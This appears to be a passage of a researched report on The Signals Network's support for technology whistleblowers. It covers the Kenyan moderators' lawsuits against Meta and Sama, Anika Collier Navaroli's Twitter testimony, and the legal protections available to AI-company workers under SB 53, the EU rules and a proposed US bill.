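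Meta next asked the labour court to pause the moderators' case while it sought to appeal to the Supreme Court. Mwananchi reported that Nduma declined because his court had no power to question the Court of Appeal's decision and its only task was to hear the petition. Foxglove's director, Martha Dark, accuses Meta of using "legal tricks to delay the case". Any foreign company may contest jurisdiction, and the question was new in Kenya, but Meta had already lost on it repeatedly, and the moderators were out of work throughout.

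Nduma was due to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without setting a new date. One of the moderators, Kiana Monique Arendse, said the long fight had made it hard for her to find work and support her family, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). She and the others considered asking the chief justice to step in.

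### What the court decided in April 2026

On 27 April 2026, allAfrica reported that the labour court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators. The ruling was almost certainly not a final victory, although the summary in Ground News' *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* (2026) makes it sound like one.

Five days earlier, Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) described what appears to be the same ruling. The court ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify. Since it was still calling witnesses, it had not yet decided the moderators' claims of forced labour, trafficking and discrimination. The order gave the moderators a chance to question the people they blame but did not award them compensation.

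The order covers Motaung because the court had already consolidated his petition with the other moderators' case.

### The end of Sama

Sama kept other work for Meta after it left content moderation, but it lost a large part of that in April 2026. On 16 April it announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi, mostly among staff on a programme that Meta had ended. Sama had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, presented the loss as normal in outsourcing, where "client programs evolve".

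In August 2026, 30 former moderators also sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them, under the code name MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not conform. By November, more than 100 former workers were seeking redress for what they call exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

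On 9 November, TIME (2026) revealed that Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. In a letter to creditors, Sama blamed lawsuits.

That is Sama's own explanation, and it is probably incomplete. The lawsuits must have brought legal fees and taken up management time, and may have put off clients. But the harm from losing the Meta contract is better documented, since Sama itself tied the 1,108 redundancies to it. Neither Sama's redundancy notice nor Alwala's statement shows whether Meta dropped Sama because of the litigation.

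The liquidation may leave the moderators little to collect if they eventually win against Sama alone. They don't yet have a judgment, and the law sets the order in which creditors are paid from a liquidated company's remaining assets. People with unsecured claims for damages usually come behind secured lenders. The liquidation may also make it harder to get evidence from Sama's former managers.

Meta's liability therefore matters even more. If the court holds that Meta employed the moderators, or that Sama acted as its agent, they can seek payment from one of the richest companies in the world. In November, the Oversight Lab, a group that works on technology and human rights in Africa, made a related complaint, arguing that outsourcing leaves workers chasing a contractor while another company benefits from their work, according to *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi,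 2026). The group wants compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of the industry.

Kenya's government has a reason to resist because it is counting on outsourcing to create jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side. Workers are better organised than they were in 2019. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, formed the first union of its kind in Africa.

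### Frances Haugen and the Ethiopia case

Frances Haugen, the best-known Facebook whistleblower, has publicly endorsed TSN, but her lawyers came from Whistleblower Aid, a separate American nonprofit.

Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to American regulators, Congress and the Wall Street Journal in 2021. The documents included Facebook's own research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and evidence that the company exempted prominent users from some of its rules. Staff had also warned that a change to the ranking of posts was rewarding outrage. Facebook said the press coverage misrepresented its research, but it paused plans for a children's version of Instagram. A group of states began investigating Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, and more than 40 states sued Meta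 in 2023.

Haugen also told Congress that Facebook was "fueling ethnic violence" in Ethiopia, which connects her disclosures to the Nairobi office where Motaung worked. In December 2022, two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group. Gunmen had killed Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The claimants say Facebook's algorithms amplified such posts and Facebook had too few moderators who spoke the right languages. Nothias notes that Haugen's documents became available online while the case was under way.

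Meta again objected that it was not a Kenyan company. The High Court rejected that objection in April 2025 because Facebook content was being moderated in Nairobi when the claimants filed their case. Meta's decision to have Sama moderate African content there helped expose it to a much larger claim. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for Meta's objections to new evidence.

### Later Meta whistleblowers

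Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that Meta retaliated when he raised this. Meta disputes his account and says he lost his job for poor performance. Psst, the nonprofit that two former TSN staff joined, helped him.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, wrote a memoir critical of the company. Meta obtained a preliminary order from an arbitrator, a private judge, that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She sued in June 2026, arguing that the order violates her right to free speech, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. Meta argues that she agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights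 For Right To Promote Memoir*.

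## What has the organisation done for insiders at Twitter, Tesla and AI companies?

Anika Collier Navaroli helped write and enforce Twitter's rules on violent and abusive posts. She told Congress that the company had ignored her team's warnings before supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. TSN represented her and helped her prepare for a public hearing in 2023. It has also supported two people, whom it did not name, in disputes with Tesla or Elon Musk. TSN campaigns for AI workers too, but none of its publicly named clients comes from an AI company.

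### What Navaroli saw at Twitter

Navaroli, a trained lawyer and journalist, joined Twitter in 2019 and soon became the most senior expert on its US safety policy team. Navaroli (2023) explained in *Written Testimony of Anika Collier Navaroli* that the team ruled on posts that neither software nor other moderators could settle, including controversial ones by politicians. Executives could overrule the team.

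In July 2019, Trump tweeted that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other Democratic congresswomen should go back to the places they came from. Twitter's guidance for moderators listed "go back to where you came from" as an example of banned abuse against immigrants. Navaroli's team recommended finding Trump in breach of the rules for the first time and putting a warning over the tweet. Del Harvey, the vice president of trust and safety, rejected the recommendation. A day or two later, Twitter deleted the example from its guidance.

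The larger dispute began in the autumn of 2020, when Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by" during a televised debate. Twitter's rules on violence covered explicit statements, such as "I am going to" or "I plan to", but not hints, so the team drafted a policy on "coded incitement to violence". Meanwhile, users were writing that they were "locked and loaded" and ready for "Civil War part two".

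Management did not approve the policy before the attack. Harvey objected that people might use such phrases to talk about defending themselves. Her concern was reasonable, since any rule against hints will catch some innocent posts, but Navaroli said the posts her team was seeing were not about self-defence.

On 5 January 2021, at a regular meeting, one of Navaroli's colleagues asked whether someone had to get shot before they could take tweets down. Another read live tweets aloud. The most senior manager there still refused to have them taken down. The next morning, Navaroli warned a Twitter lawyer that management had hamstrung her team, because she expected the company to face legal liability for what happened that day. On 8 January, fearing a second attack, she asked managers whether they wanted more blood on their hands, and Twitter then banned Trump.

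### From anonymous witness to public one

Navaroli later worked at Twitch, a video-streaming service. In July 2022, the House committee investigating the attack played a recording of her testimony at its seventh hearing, disguising her voice and calling her J. Smith. According to The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024), the Associated Press mistook the witness for a man and never corrected the error. Navaroli, who is Black and not straight, thought the error showed whom people picture as a powerful technology worker.

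She let the Washington Post name her on 22 September 2022. The Hill's *Twitter whistleblower* quotes her interview with the Post, in which she said she was exposing herself and her family to "extreme risk" and called the period one of the most isolating of her life. The Markup reports that she testified to Congress again that month.

TSN's later policy paper wrongly dates her whistleblowing to 2023. By then she had given evidence twice and was publicly known.

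The January 6 committee made good use of Anika Collier Navaroli in its televised hearing but less in its conclusions. Whistleblower Network News' *Twitter Whistleblower Anika Collier Navaroli Wanted More* says the committee's final report disappointed her. She told CNN that its findings about social media needed "to come to light", according to The Signals Network's *Twitter whistleblower warns Jan. 6 could happen again*. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic member of the committee, seems to have agreed that there was more to say. He said in February 2023 that the committee had tens of thousands of violent statements from Twitter and other platforms, and that the subject deserved its own full hearing.

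### The February 2023 hearing

Raskin was speaking at a hearing on a different subject, Twitter's decision in October 2020 to block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Republicans had taken control of the House, and James Comer, the new chairman of its Oversight Committee, called three former Twitter executives to explain the decision. The Democrats called Navaroli, who had played no part in it.

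All four witnesses had asked for subpoenas, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Protecting Speech from Government Interference and Social Media Bias, Part I* (2023). A subpoena can help a witness who has signed an NDA, because it is harder for a former employer to punish testimony that Congress has compelled.

TSN's legal director acted as co-counsel for Anika Collier Navaroli. The Government Accountability Project's *Twitter Whistleblower Anika Collier Navaroli to Testify at House Oversight Hearing* (2023) announced that its lawyer David Seide had joined her team for the hearing. The Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, also helped her prepare. TSN was thus much more involved in the legal work than in Daniel Motaung's case against Meta, which Foxglove has run.

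Democrats used Navaroli's evidence to answer the accusation that Twitter had favoured them. Ocasio-Cortez went through the deleted example with her and concluded, "So much for bias against right-wing on Twitter." Gerald Connolly asked about a crude insult that the model Chrissy Teigen had tweeted at Trump in 2019. Navaroli said the White House had asked Twitter to remove it. Her team had to count the insults in the tweet because the rules allowed up to three. Twitter left the tweet up (Michigan Public, 2023).

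She took part in the dispute over the "go back" tweet but heard about the White House request from her supervisors, so her evidence about the request is weaker.

Republicans mostly ignored her. None of them challenged her account of the meeting on 5 January, although Harvey was not there to give her side. Lisa McClain asked Yoel Roth, a former head of trust and safety, how often he had met Navaroli to discuss her areas of expertise. "We did not," he said. His answer suggests she was some way from the top of the company, but not that she was wrong about her own meetings. Nick Langworthy agreed with her that too few people had too much power over what others could say, then used the point against the three executives. Lauren Boebert thanked Musk for firing "you four", though Navaroli had left Twitter before he bought it.

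Clay Higgins was more threatening, telling all four witnesses that they had knowingly interfered in the 2020 election and that after the investigation "comes the arrest part". Two Democrats objected that members were coming close to intimidating witnesses, and Comer denied that anyone had threatened them. Higgins's remarks were a good reason to have two lawyers, even though an arrest was never likely, especially for someone who had nothing to do with the laptop decision.

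Navaroli was careful about what she claimed, and when Summer Lee asked whether the unused policy could have saved lives, she said she couldn't speculate. The Signals Network's *Whistleblower to Congress* quotes her as warning the committee, "If we do not fix social media, January 6th will happen again," but that sentence is in neither the hearing record nor her written statement. She said that violence would happen again "if we continue to do nothing".

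### Musk, the Twitter Files and the threats

In December 2022, about five weeks after buying Twitter, Musk began releasing internal documents through selected journalists. Republicans treated these "Twitter Files" as proof that the old management had suppressed conservatives. Boebert said at the hearing that Twitter staff had told her the night before that the company had once limited her account's visibility. Raskin complained that Democrats had no such access.

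Musk's material therefore supported a very different account from Navaroli's. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can be lenient with a president and strict with less prominent politicians.

The Signals Network says several employees' names, including hers and Roth's, were deliberately left unredacted in the files. It says both then received death threats and were doxed, meaning someone published their private information. Its paper gives the release date as December 2023, a year after the files actually came out.

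Roth's sworn testimony supports the general picture but gives a different cause for the worst of what happened to him. He blamed a false allegation, shared by Musk, that Roth condoned paedophilia, and the Daily Mail's publication of where he lived. He had to leave and sell his home. He said junior employees as far away as Manila had been through as much or worse. Navaroli told the committee only that "doxing and harassment are real". The claim that she received death threats comes from TSN, but it is easy to believe given what happened to her colleagues.

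### The Tesla and Musk cases

TSN's 2024 paper says that Tesla and Musk have a long history of suing people who try to blow the whistle and that TSN was supporting "two such individuals". The paper does not name them or say what they disclosed.

Neither appears among the public cases on The Signals Network's *Impact* page, which says that TSN also supports many anonymous whistleblowers. Anyone facing a lawsuit has good reason to avoid TSN's publicity. But their absence means outsiders cannot judge what TSN did for them or whether it worked, so these cases should count for little in an assessment of its record.

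### Can outsiders hold technology companies to account without insiders?

In the same paper, TSN used these cases to argue more broadly that technology companies hide what they do behind trade secrecy, privacy law, NDAs and lawsuits, so regulators and lawmakers know too little to intervene. TSN considers the problem most urgent in AI. It says the biggest revelations of the past decade have come from employees, who took large personal risks, and that more employees would speak if more of them had support. It concludes that accountability is "impossible" without whistleblowers.

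It makes four proposals:

- give technology workers free, confidential legal advice and teach them their rights;
- provide legal, financial, psychological and security support for those who speak out;
- help whistleblowers reach the press, politicians and expert campaign groups;
- strengthen the law, with better defences against SLAPPs, tighter limits on NDAs and protection for people who go to the media.

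TSN also wants companies to be accountable for their own reporting channels, which it says should be free of conflicts of interest. Most of the list describes what TSN already does, so the paper is partly a case for funding groups like TSN. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the word "impossible" is accurate.

Hannah Bloch-Wehba's *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, which TSN cites, supports the weaker claim that insiders prompt hearings, bills and press coverage. These put a subject on the political agenda, but a company can attend a hearing without changing anything. Navaroli's evidence reached two congressional committees, but neither hearing could make Twitter adopt her team's policy.

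TSN's EdTech Exposed project was an exception because it relied on Human Rights Watch's technical research, not on a whistleblower. Outsiders can often examine a product that way, but they have much more trouble finding out what managers knew and why they rejected a warning, which Navaroli could tell them.

Insiders also see only part of a company. Navaroli and the Twitter Files described Twitter in the same period, and each party in Congress took from them the story it preferred. A regulator with the power to demand complete records could have checked both accounts. Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for such a regulator, though they can show it where to look.

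TSN's claim that each whistleblower it supports will encourage dozens more is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. TSN's best example is Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook employee, who said Frances Haugen's testimony had encouraged her to testify too.

The legal proposals are easier to defend. California's Silenced No More Act, which Ifeoma Ozoma campaigned for, limits NDAs that hide harassment and discrimination. But it would not help an engineer who wanted to warn the public about an unsafe product.

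### Work on AI companies

Most of TSN's known work on AI companies is advocacy. In July 2024, news broke that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's employment agreements made staff give up their right to federal whistleblower rewards. Jennifer Gibson, then TSN's legal director, called the news "awful, but not surprising" in The Signals Network's *OpenAI whistleblowers’ complaint to the SEC & our new Chief of Staff* (2024). She argued that AI regulation would fail unless it protected the people inside the companies.

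Gibson stated as fact that the agreements were illegal, but the complainants were asking the SEC to investigate whether they were. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the complainants were anonymous, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* identified their lawyer as Stephen Kohn. TSN commented on the case but did not claim to represent anyone in it.

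A similar complaint might get less attention now. Under an SEC rule, companies may not stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says the SEC has made enforcing that rule a lower priority.

In 2025, TSN joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in asking OpenAI to be more open about its planned restructuring. It also backed a campaign for the leading AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to The Signals Network's *Meeting the Moment*. This demand is modest but useful, because a published policy lets employees see how to report a concern before they have one and lets outsiders check whether the company follows it.

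TSN has also signed a coalition letter urging Congress not to block state AI laws. The Signals Network's *Standing Up for State AI Protections and Whistleblowers* argues that AI workers would find it much harder to come forward without those laws. The letter is right that they could lose specific protections, but they would probably still have general ones. Debevoise notes that people who lose their jobs after raising concerns about AI risks may be able to sue under ordinary employment law in California and New York.

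TSN's most practical advice concerns whistleblowers' own use of AI. In The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026), the employment lawyer Dave Jochnowitz says that more and more clients use AI tools to write everything, even their first email to a lawyer and the summary of their case. He warns that this could have legal consequences, particularly if they enter sensitive information about their employer. The danger is greatest for employees of AI companies, who might be describing their company's misconduct to its own chatbot.

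AI workers anywhere in the world can apply to TSN's protection fund. According to AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund*, the fund can cover expenses including legal fees, temporary relocation, therapy and some living costs, though not long-term ones. The fund prefers to pay for future expenses, and an application takes one or two days. AIWI advises people not to write from a work device or attach documents to their first message.

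It is unclear how many AI workers have used this support, because TSN combines technology and AI cases in its figures. Together they made up 11% of its cases in 2025. Some of those clients may work at AI companies and want to stay anonymous.

### Do the new AI laws protect people who go to the press?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it is now in force. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents at the largest AI developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), companies may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on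 its response.

The law has two large gaps for the kind of person TSN usually helps. It leaves out many employees who might notice a danger, because they don't have a safety job. And it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists.

The European Union is more generous. Since November 2025, people have been able to report suspected violations of its AI Act anonymously to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. The EU Whistleblower Protection Directive was due to protect them against retaliation from 2 August 2026. Before then, it covered only some AI-related reports, such as those about product safety or personal data. The directive can also protect people who go to the press, but only if they meet the same extra conditions Mark MacGann would have faced, such as reporting to the authorities first.

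The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it had not become law by January 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would cover more people than SB 53, including former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, substantial dangers to public safety or national security, and security failures that might let someone steal AI technology. The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and employers but, like SB 53, not to the press.

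SB 53 therefore does little to protect an AI worker in California who speaks to a reporter. If the law covers the worker's job, it would protect a report of the danger to the attorney general, but not necessarily a later interview.
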